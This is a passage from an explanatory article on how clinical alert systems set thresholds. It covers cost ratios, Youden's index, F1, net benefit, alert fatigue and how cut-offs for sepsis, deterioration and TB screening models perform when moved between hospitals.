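| Stated cost ratio of 5 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Maximum F1 | 0.153 | 5.5 |
| Youden's index | 0.044 | 22 |
| 90% sensitivity | 0.023 | 42 |
| Constant in the software | 0.72 | 0.4 |

An earlier version of the software contained the constant 0.72, labelled as the value that maximised F1, but nobody had derived it from data. This threshold implies that a false alert is about two and a half times as bad as missing a patient who is about to collapse, which probably nobody intended. In one test, it caught 4.3% of the windows that came before an event.

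One way to choose a threshold is to fix the sensitivity, for example by requiring the system to catch at least 90% of events. Boulanger argues that the share of events caught is the natural way to specify an early-warning system. Van Calster and colleagues object that the same 90% can require very different thresholds, depending on the base rate and on how well the model separates patients who will have the event from those who won't. Boulanger reports about 12 alerts for each true one at this setting, but that average includes patients at high risk. Among patients right at the cut-off, only 2.3% will have the event, so the last few events caught each come with about 42 false alerts.

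**Youden's index** is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and researchers often choose the cut-off that makes it largest. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. This claim still appears in papers such as *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, which also warns that the index rarely suits clinical needs. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that the claim holds only when half the population has the condition. The index gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, but the groups with and without the condition may differ greatly in size. At a base rate of 25%, it treats one miss as equal to three false positives, and at 75% the ratio is reversed.

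Smits illustrates this with two invented groups of 120 people and a test that has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. At the lowest of three possible cut-offs, the test gives 36 false positives and 6 misses in the group with a base rate of 25%, but 12 false positives and 18 misses in the group with a base rate of 75%. Youden's index gives the same cut-off for both groups, but someone who considered the two errors equally bad would choose a higher cut-off for the first group. Smits objects to using the index by default, but he doesn't reject it altogether, since a health service screening for a rare disease may well want to count misses heavily.

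**Maximum F1.** F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. It is popular in machine learning for rare events because correctly giving no alert for healthy people doesn't raise it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. Boulanger's figures fit this well. At a cut-off of 0.153, the system catches 35.2% of positive windows and 27.9% of its alerts are true. This gives an F1 of 0.31, half of which is about 0.156.

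The F1 cut-off therefore depends on how good the model is and not on the harm of a miss. A better model, with an F1 of 0.8, would have a cut-off of 0.4, as if missed events had become less serious. With a useless model, alerting for everyone would give the highest F1. Boulanger's F1 cut-off is close to the one for a cost ratio of 5, but this is a coincidence, and he chose the 5 only for illustration.

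Staff can answer only so many alerts per shift, so a ward may choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number manageable. But this treats false alerts as harmless up to the limit and unacceptable beyond it, and it raises the threshold on days when many patients are very ill. The ward also has to specify what counts as one alert for the limit to mean much. At 90% sensitivity, Boulanger's system would produce 7.07 alerts per patient in an eight-hour shift if every five-minute window above the threshold counted, but 0.70 if the software merged alerts from the same episode. Boulanger acknowledges a related weakness in his cost formula, which treats each window as a separate decision even though a nurse responds to an episode.

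**Net benefit.** This measure starts from a stated threshold t and uses the cost ratio it implies to subtract false positives from true ones:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and the threshold sets the exchange rate.

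At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9), or 0.44. Giving all 894 women the extensive operation would have had a net benefit of 0.43. This small difference is easier to judge as a number of operations. The model would have spared 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation and missed 20 cancers. A 10% threshold counts one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 operations, or 13 per 100 women.

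Clinicians can't use net benefit to choose the threshold, because they need a threshold to calculate it. They can use it to check whether a disagreement about the threshold affects the decision to use a model. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians with different thresholds in that range all had reason to use it.

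### Who decides what the errors cost

Doctors seldom talk about cost ratios, but they may be willing to say how many people they would test to find one case. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a doctor would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. The doctor might accept more biopsies for a younger patient with children at school and fewer for an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

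Trial results can sometimes largely determine the threshold. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For someone with a 10% risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. The only remaining judgement is whether the two harms are equally serious. Thresholds for ward alerts are harder to set because the "treatment" is a doctor's visit, and its effect varies a great deal. Boulanger knows of no measured cost ratio for deterioration alerts in cardiac intensive care and recommends that each hospital work out its own.

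Clinicians also disagree about the threshold. When researchers discussed ADNEX with clinicians from several countries, the thresholds they considered acceptable ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 unnecessary extensive operations to treat one cancer properly, compared with 1.5 at 40%. The clinicians all agreed that missing a cancer was worse than an unnecessary extensive operation, but their thresholds still differed eightfold. This is evidence against Smits's suggestion that a rough idea of which error is worse is enough to choose a threshold.

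When nobody can measure the harm from errors, designers may justify a threshold by argument instead. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) presents a protocol from the Santander bank's AI laboratory that recommends whether to automate a job. The protocol scores the job from 0 to 1 on four risks: lost know-how, weaker resilience, exposure to regulators and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them blocks full automation. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues argue that the threshold should be cautious because a bank can reverse a decision to keep a human role but can't undo the damage from wrongly removing one. They set it at 0.70, the point where they believe the damage exceeds what a bank could repair.

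This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show why the threshold should be 0.70 rather than 0.5. The scores are weighted sums of ratings and yes-or-no answers, not probabilities, so the cost formula can't be used to calculate a threshold. Using 0.70 for all four risks also assumes that the same score means equally serious harm for each risk.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues checked how far the threshold could rise before the advice changed in four invented examples. The narrowest margin was 14.3%, for a job that scored 0.80. They conclude that decisions resting on a single failed score are robust. But the scores that blocked automation were 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83, and the job that passed scored no more than 0.23 on anything, so the check included no scores near the threshold. A job that scored 0.72 would change category if the threshold rose by 3%. They had also used the same four examples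 to help justify the thresholds. They acknowledge that the numbers came from discussion among the laboratory's own experts, and a comparison with past automation decisions has not yet produced results.

### How false alerts change the response

The calculations so far have assumed that someone acts on every alert. Hussain and colleagues recount a case from 2010 in which an agitated patient in intensive care kept pulling off the finger clip that measured blood oxygen. This set off an alarm each time, and the staff stopped paying attention to the alarms. When the patient's oxygen level really did fall, alarms sounded for an hour without a response, until the patient stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage.

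Alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after many useless ones, can make a more sensitive system protect fewer people. If 70 patients are deteriorating, the system alerts for 56 of them, and staff act on 90% of alerts, about 50 patients get help. Suppose a lower threshold raises the 56 to 65 but adds many false alerts. If staff then act on only 70% of alerts, about 46 patients get help.

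False alerts take up staff time, and each one may also weaken the response to later true alerts. A designer who counts only the lost time will set the threshold too low. In principle, the designer should decide how staff ought to respond, then choose the alarm setting that produces that response. Hussain and colleagues set out the equations for this, but after a thorough search they found no mathematical model of how staff adjust to an alarm's error rate. They suggest measuring the response over a narrow range of settings, because testing a wide range on real patients would be unethical.

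Evidence from overrides is plentiful but hard to interpret. Boulanger cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode between about half and 96% of drug-safety alerts. These figures show that prescribers find most of these alerts useless, and they may well be right. At the teaching hospital with the anticoagulant alerts, pharmacists objected to few of the overrides they reviewed. But if the reviewed cases were typical, in three years prescribers there overrode about 1,000 alerts that should have led to a change. An override rate can't show how many of those alerts they would have acted on if there had been fewer alerts overall.

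Interrupting prescribers less often probably improves compliance. According to Boulanger, they comply with alerts more when software grades the alerts by severity and interrupts only for the most serious. Such a system effectively has two thresholds, a low one for showing a quiet notice and a high one for interrupting.

Hussain and colleagues warn that if alarms become nearly perfect, staff may trust them completely and stop checking patients themselves. They even propose that a monitor should be inaccurate enough to prevent this, though their study of 54 patient assessments did not test the idea. They also cite a figure that about 80% of intensive-care alarms are irrelevant, so too much accuracy is not the pressing problem.

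### When users set the threshold

Nurses and doctors often don't adjust a patient monitor's alarm limits, even though they know things about the patient that the manufacturer can't. Balzer, Agha-Mir-Salim and Poncette (2023) cite earlier work showing that limits commonly stay at the manufacturer's settings or carry over from the previous shift. Factory limits are likely to be too cautious, because a manufacturer could be blamed for a missed emergency but doesn't have to respond to the alarms.

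Balzer and colleagues surveyed staff in two intensive care units at a large German hospital. Respondents considered it important to adapt alarm limits to the patient, which suggests that they do not think the factory limits are right. For patients with chronic lung disease in respiratory failure, for example, they typically wanted an urgent alarm when oxygen saturation fell below 88%, and they chose different limits for other conditions. Nurses and doctors disagreed about the lower heart-rate limit for these patients and for patients who had just had a seizure. Only 73 of the 253 people invited completed the survey, and it recorded the limits they said they wanted, not the limits they actually set.

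In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) identify two obstacles that would make it hard for users to set thresholds well even with perfect controls. Users react strongly to false alarms, which distorts their judgement of where the threshold should be, and they can't easily collect the information needed to set it. A nurse hears every false alarm but may see only a few real emergencies in a month. Over ten emergencies, a monitor with 90% sensitivity will miss one on average and a monitor with 80% sensitivity will miss two, so nobody could reliably tell them apart from experience. Meyer and Sheridan conclude that users are unlikely to choose adequate settings, and that designers should analyse these difficulties before letting users adjust thresholds.

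Some proposed aids could make the bias worse. Hussain and colleagues describe a suggestion that a monitor offer a link to its settings after a nurse ignores five alarms in a row. This would save time, but it would prompt the nurse to change the threshold when false alarms are most irritating, and no similar prompt would follow a missed event.

Some monitors can already set limits around a patient's current readings, but this has its own risk. If a monitor kept doing this without notifying staff, the limits could follow a slow decline downwards and no alarm would sound. Hussain and colleagues also saw staff switch off alarms for patients for whom they could do nothing more, so staff can use limits to inform colleagues about a patient, and automatic adjustment would erase that information.

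Some evidence suggests that training helps. In a 2010 study by Graham and Cvach, described by Hussain and colleagues, nurses learned to fit alarm limits to each patient and to revise them as the patient's condition changed. Critical monitor alarms on the unit fell by 43% without apparent harm, but missed emergencies are rare enough that one unit could have had a few more without anyone noticing. Few hospitals provide such training, which takes time and money.

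## What happens to a threshold in a new setting

When a hospital adopts an alert system from another hospital, the threshold usually comes with it, either as a fixed part of the rule or as the vendor's suggestion. Whether that threshold still works depends on how the two hospitals differ. The base rate may be higher or lower. The mix of patients may differ, for instance with more older people who have several illnesses. An input may mean something different because staff record it under another code or measure it with another device. The relation between the inputs and the outcome may also differ, so that patients with identical readings have a different risk. Most moves involve several of these changes at once, which makes it hard to tell why a threshold failed.

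### A lower base rate

In the earlier example, 70 of 1,000 invented patients deteriorated. The system alerted for 80% of them and gave no alert for 90% of the others. Suppose another hospital adopts the system for a ward where only 20 in 1,000 deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate 7% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 56 | 16 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
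| Positive predictive value | 38% | 14% |
| False alerts per true alert | 1.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the true alerts disappear, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly everyone on both wards is a patient who won't deteriorate. More than one alert in three used to be true, and now only one in seven is, even though the rule is unchanged and no less accurate for patients who deteriorate or for those who don't. If a miss is as bad as five false alerts, 16 true alerts justify at most 80 false ones. The system now produces 98, so the hospital would be better off without it.

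A model that produces probabilities has the same problem, because the old base rate is built into its estimates. When the base rate falls from 7% to 2%, the odds of the event fall to about 27% of what they were. A patient with a predicted risk of 17% then has a true risk of about 5%. The cost formula still gives a threshold of 17% for a cost ratio of 5, but that threshold is meant for patients whose true risk is 17%.

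These calculations assume that patients who deteriorate look the same in both places, and that patients who don't deteriorate also look the same. Real hospitals usually differ in these respects too.

### A different mix of patients

Most of the evidence here comes from sepsis alerts, and much of it concerns one company, Epic. Its record software serves more than 40% of the American inpatient market, and Epic also sells models that run inside the software. The second version of its sepsis model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability.

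*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's scores at three Boston-area hospitals while it ran with its scores hidden from staff. The study used the general version of the model, not fitted to local patients, and the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The results differed greatly by age.

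| Age | Hospital stays | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 16,485 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

The positive predictive value of the alerts was 14% in the oldest group, lower than in the youngest, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group. With the youngest group's sensitivity and specificity, it would have been about 77% at the oldest group's base rate of 7%. It was so much lower because a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis also scored 25 or more. Presumably many of the signs that raise the score are common in ill older people for other reasons.

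A hospital can therefore get more alerts just because its patients are older. At the Boston hospitals, about 140 in 1,000 stays reached the cut-off. If 60% of patients were over 69 and 10% were under 34, and patients of each age were otherwise like Boston's, about 240 in 1,000 stays would reach it.

A model's performance also varies between departments. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, also without showing anyone the scores. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Many people in an emergency department plainly don't have sepsis, so they are easy to rank below those who do. Ranking is harder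 in intensive care, where almost everyone has alarming readings.

The cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity also differed, at 9 for the whole group and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the whole group had visited the emergency department and gone home, and only 0.3% of those visitors had sepsis. A hospital that leaves these visitors out when it chooses a threshold can therefore get one twice as high, even with the same model and the same admitted patients.

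### Inputs that mean something else

In 2011, clinics in Indianapolis began sending patient records to a rules engine in Massachusetts, which returned reminders about preventive care. The clinics already had their own rules for the same purposes. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (Dixon, Simonaitis and colleagues, 2014) compared the results of both sets of rules for 11 reminders across 405 visits.

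The two sets agreed least on what looks like the simplest rule, which reminds the doctor to measure blood pressure if the record has no reading from the past 12 months. The remote engine searched for readings under the standard code for systolic blood pressure, but the clinics stored theirs under a related code for systolic blood pressure while sitting. At 127 of the 211 visits where the remote rule produced a reminder, the local rule produced none. Some of the 127 may have had other causes, but the mismatched code is the obvious explanation. Raising the threshold from 12 months to 24 would not have helped, since the engine would still have found no reading. Its engineers later expanded the list of codes it recognised.

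A code can also match when it shouldn't. One young man's record contained the code for angina because he had chest pain from a gunshot wound. The remote engine treated angina as a sign of coronary artery disease and suggested aspirin or a similar drug to prevent clots. The local rules didn't treat that code as strong evidence of heart disease, so they made no suggestion.

Most of the rules transferred better than this. After adjustment for chance, agreement was almost perfect for 7 of the 11. But the rules were simple, and Dixon and colleagues expect more disagreement over complicated ones, which give two teams more opportunities to make different choices.

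Measuring devices can cause the same problem without any change of code. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and many of these devices tend to read too high in people with dark skin. Suppose one reads 3 percentage points too high (an invented figure, since the error varies by patient and device). A patient whose true saturation is 91% then shows 94%, and NEWS2 gives 1 point instead of 3. The total is 2 points too low, and the rule to call a doctor for any single score of 3 is not triggered. For this patient, the chart's cut-off of 91% is effectively 88%. A hospital that serves more people with dark skin would miss more cases of low oxygen with the same chart, and its records would look normal.

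### The same readings, a different risk

Better treatment can make an old danger sign less dangerous, as happened with blood urea nitrogen in the intensive-care records described earlier. The opposite change, in which a sign becomes more dangerous, is worse for an alert system because more of the patients it classes as safe then have bad outcomes.

*Risk prediction for 12-month post-prostatectomy urinary incontinence to support survivorship care* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fitted to 726 men who had their prostates removed at one centre in China between 2020 and 2023. A year after the catheter came out, 51 of them still had some urinary incontinence. Youden's index gave a cut-off of 0.128, which flagged 42 of the 51. The researchers then applied the same model and cut-off to 465 men who had the operation at the same centre in the next 18 months. It flagged 19 of the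 38 who had incontinence, so sensitivity fell from 82% to 50%.

The base rate rose slightly, from 7.0% to 8.2%, but that alone can't change sensitivity. The mix of cases also shifted a little, with more men having robotic surgery and fewer losing the nerves on both sides of the prostate, which should have improved their chances. The model predicted an average risk of 5.9% for the later group, well below the 8.2% who had the problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be unrecorded changes in surgery or aftercare, or changes in how the outcome was assessed or how the predictors relate to it.

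Some of the drop may not reflect a real change. The team chose the cut-off on the same patients it used to calculate the 82%, which inflates that figure. It also estimated that a model with this many candidate predictors needed about 3,000 patients, four times as many as the team had. With only 38 later events, the later sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

In both periods, about a third of the men above the cut-off were incontinent (a positive predictive value of 34%), so staff who followed them up would have had no reason to suspect the threshold. The extra missed cases were all among men below the cut-off, who had not been flagged.

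### Epic's models from one hospital to the next

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights everywhere, so differences in its performance come from the hospitals and from how researchers tested it. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled 22 independent studies of several Epic tools. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Tools that predict readmission and death within the coming months also fell short of Epic's figures. The Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, averaged 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80.

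Results varied widely around the averages. For every tool with enough studies to pool, at least 93% of the variation came from real differences between the results rather than chance. Across nine hospitals in one study of the sepsis model, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from very sick patients' other conditions. An AUROC of 0.54 is barely above chance, so no choice of threshold would make the score useful.

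Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and let each customer refit it to data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The study covered 227,091 encounters, 3.3% of them with sepsis. For each system, the researchers calculated the score threshold that would catch 60% of the patients with sepsis before its onset.

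| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

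With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. But each health system had refitted the model to its own records, so a score of 14 in Michigan and a score of 14 in Atlanta came from different versions, and some of the spread in cut-offs may only reflect different scales. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving a cut-off to a new setting. It does show that a hospital can't assume a neighbour's cut-off will suit its own fitted version of a model, even when the product name is the same.

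Sensitivity was 60% everywhere, so the differences in positive predictive value don't depend on the scale of the scores. MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's base rate, but a larger share of its alerts were true because only 4% of its patients without sepsis reached the cut-off, compared with 17% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 6%. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting patients who arrive with sepsis than those who develop it in hospital, who tend to be more complicated cases. Large referral centres such as Michigan and OHSU have more of these cases.

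The 60% also favors the model because it leaves out some sepsis cases. During a patient's first hour, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count, so the researchers excluded everyone who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, a cut-off of 14 catches about 42% of cases.

Live alerts may also have improved the apparent results, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can lead a doctor to order both. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version went live and the previous version had already been producing alerts.

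The Boston study comes closer to testing a single threshold in a new setting, because it used the general model and the vendor's suggested cut-off of 25. That cut-off gave a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 88% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. The other four systems had needed cut-offs ranging from 14 to 37 to reach a similar sensitivity. We can't tell from one health system whether the Boston result was luck, and the two teams counted correct detections differently. Tuttle and colleagues credited the model only if the score reached the cut-off within the eight hours before sepsis.

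They also judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what staff would experience. This gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when each hospital stay counted once. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could mute a later true one. The length of the mute is also set by hand, and it too may suit one hospital's patients better than another's.

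### When the definition of the event changes

Two hospitals with identical patients can disagree about which patients had sepsis if they define it differently. A new definition immediately changes the relation between inputs and outcome, even if the patients and their care stay the same.

Dutta and colleagues compared three common definitions of sepsis. They found that 2.9% of their patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use. The figure was 2.0% under the American government's definition for tracking the disease across the population, and 1.2% under the definition behind its hospital quality measure, SEP-1. At the cut-off of 9, the model flagged about 42,000 visits and stays, and 11.4% of these went on to meet Sepsis-3. Only 2,366 patients met SEP-1, so at most 5.6% of the flags could have been correct under that definition.

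The model nevertheless ranked patients better for SEP-1 (AUROC 0.94) than for Sepsis-3 (0.89), even though it was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition. A hospital that compared only the AUROCs would conclude that the model suits SEP-1 best and would not expect so many false alerts.

Epic's sepsis model for children is also the subject of a dispute over definitions. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a *JAMA Pediatrics* study of 166,943 visits by children to eight emergency departments in New York. The model identified 36% of the 189 children with sepsis, and 3% of its alerts were correct. It identified 22% of Black children with sepsis, and it also did worse for children under five and at smaller hospitals.

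Sepsis is so rare in this group, at about 1 visit in 900, that nearly any alert would have a low positive predictive value. Specificity, calculated from the published figures, was almost 99%, yet there were still about 32 false alerts for each true one. The rarity also explains the model's one impressive result, that 99% of children without an alert did not have sepsis. A system that never alerted would score 99.9% on that measure. But the low base rate does not explain the model's sensitivity of only 36%.

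Epic replied that the researchers had judged the model by the Phoenix criteria, which identify sepsis differently from the model's own, and that each hospital validates and configures the model for its own patients. It also pointed to a hospital system in Atlanta where children with sepsis received intravenous fluids faster after the system began using the model. The point about criteria is fair, since some of the 121 missed children might not count as misses under another definition, but the difference in criteria doesn't obviously explain why the model missed more Black children. If a threshold works only for hospitals that share the developer's definition, hospitals need to know that before they rely on the alerts.

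### Thresholds that seem to have travelled

Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, a neural network, from the records of patients at its own hospital in 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at each department, so the model still ranked patients well in another state, in another kind of hospital and during the Covid pandemic.

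A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work in a new setting. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, has a table showing how a cut-off of 0.6 would have performed at each department.

| Emergency department | Base rate | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 84% | 19.5% | 29 |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 82% | 18.6% | 12 |
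| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 86% | 17.9% | 3 |
| Green | 1.0% | 91% | 12.8% | 3 |

The same threshold caught between 82% and 91% of cases at every site, a much more stable result than in the Epic studies. Positive predictive value was lowest where sepsis was rarest, but it fell less than the base rate alone would predict. If Akron City and Green had differed only in base rate, about 6% of Green's alerts would have been true. The actual share was twice that, probably because Green is a department with no hospital attached, and its patients without sepsis had milder problems that were easier to tell apart from sepsis.

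The position of the cut-off may also have helped. At Akron City, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 would have reduced alerts only from 34 to 29 a day, so few patients had scores in between. If scores at another hospital were slightly higher or lower, few patients would move across the cut-off. The same shift would affect many more patients if their scores were clustered near it.

The study compares the four departments with each other, though, not with Duke, and all four belong to one organisation. Valan and colleagues also used the definition of sepsis that Duke had used to build the model, which removes one of the most common reasons a threshold fails. Nobody in Ohio saw the alerts, so the study can't show how staff would have responded.

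RWJBarnabas Health introduced alerts based on Epic's Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. When a patient's score passes 60, the software sends a message to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, critical care staff who go to the bedside. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software holds back the message if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care only, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These exceptions remove many alerts that would be correct but useless.

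The results, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients. The death rate among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The team came to see the patient in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

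This result is more encouraging than any AUROC because it concerns deaths. But the study compared patients before and after the change, and other things may have improved over that time. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk. The later patients were therefore apparently somewhat less ill, and adjustment can only account for differences that were recorded. Pennic writes that the study proved the benefit of the alerts, which is too strong a claim for this design. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

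It is even harder to credit the threshold of 60. The health system spent several years preparing its approach, first refining the alerts at its main teaching hospital, and then used the same threshold throughout. The published accounts of the study do not compare 60 with any other cut-off or give the sensitivity at each hospital. The same index has produced different results elsewhere. In a San Diego study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, a cut-off of 60 caught 30% of events and gave false alerts in 8% of cases without an event. Among Covid patients in Michigan, a cut-off of 69 gave false alerts in 20% of such cases, while at Yale a cut-off of 41 did so in only 9%. The studies counted events in different ways, which may explain part of the gap, but a higher cut-off should not produce twice the rate of false alerts if the score means the same thing in both places.

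The New Jersey hospitals may have succeeded with a threshold that was only roughly right for some of them. Sending a critical care nurse or doctor to check on a patient after a false alert takes fairly little effort. About one in five patients above the threshold of 60 died, so most of them probably warranted a visit.

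## Recalibrating scores and thresholds with local data

A roughly right threshold may be good enough when a false alert leads only to a bedside visit. A hospital has more reason to fit the score or the cut-off to its own patients when a false alert leads to a scan or a strong drug. Some methods need only local scores, while others need hundreds of local events.

All of these methods leave the ranking of patients essentially unchanged, so they can't fix a score that ranks badly. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals, then ran each hospital's live cases through the other hospitals' models. The average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.94 to 0.86, a loss that a new cut-off can't recover. Sun and colleagues recommend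 "calibrating" the model at each hospital, by which they mean training it afresh.

### Matching the share of patients flagged

The least demanding method needs only the system's scores for recent local cases, not the patients' outcomes. A hospital decides what share of patients to flag and sets the cut-off so that this share scores above it. To flag 15%, it uses the 85th percentile of local scores. A few hundred cases give a usable estimate.

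Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how Médecins Sans Frontières used local data to set a cut-off in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Software scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis, and people who score above the cut-off give sputum for a laboratory test. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%. The team ran the old X-rays through the software and found that a cut-off of 25 would refer the same share. After two weeks of live use, the referral rate was 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later, after consulting staff and programme managers, the team raised it to 32.

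The first change may have been a response to noise, since a figure of 35% from 641 people could be off by almost 4 points by chance. The second had a clearer effect. Referrals fell from 32.6% to under 25% of people screened, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Per 1,000 people, that is at least 76 fewer referrals, including 7 that would have found a case. Accepting that trade-off treats one missed case as about as bad as 10 unnecessary referrals. The comparison is rough because the team screened different people in the two periods.

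Matching the old share of alerts keeps the workload steady regardless of how ill the patients are. In the earlier invented example, a system alerted for 149 of 1,000 patients on a ward where 7% deteriorated, and for 114 on a ward where 2% did. To match the first ward's share, the second would have to lower its cut-off and accept 35 more alerts per 1,000 patients, even though it already had too many false alerts.

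The method works better when the two populations are alike. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports a model that flagged the 20% of patients at highest risk in each of two American health-care regions. It caught 44.5% of asthma attacks in one region and 46.1% in the other, with positive predictive values of 14.2% and 15.4%. These figures imply a base rate between 6% and 7% in both regions.

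Engineers can also use percentiles to set thresholds when they have data only from normal operation. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) wanted to detect when a simulated walking robot met unfamiliar conditions. In normal walking, 95% of readings were below about 0.15, so they set the first warning threshold at 0.2. They set a second at 0.5 to detect a sensor fault combined with a control delay, but the average reading under that combination was 0.496, so only spikes crossed the threshold. Banerjee and Goan advise checking such thresholds against conditions known to be safe and unsafe before deployment.

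A matched cut-off also stops being valid when the software changes. The Stop TB Partnership, which supports tuberculosis programmes, warns that no single cut-off gives the same results across X-ray software products, or even across versions of one product.

### Correcting for a new base rate

If the score is a probability, a hospital that knows its own base rate can correct it. With π as the base rate where the model was built and π′ as the local one,

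new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)].

When the base rate falls from 7% to 2%, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.27. A predicted risk of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which become 0.116, so the corrected risk is about 0.10. A hospital that can't change the model's output can get the same alerts by moving the cut-off. For a cost ratio of 5, the cut-off on the uncorrected scale rises from 0.17 to 0.42.

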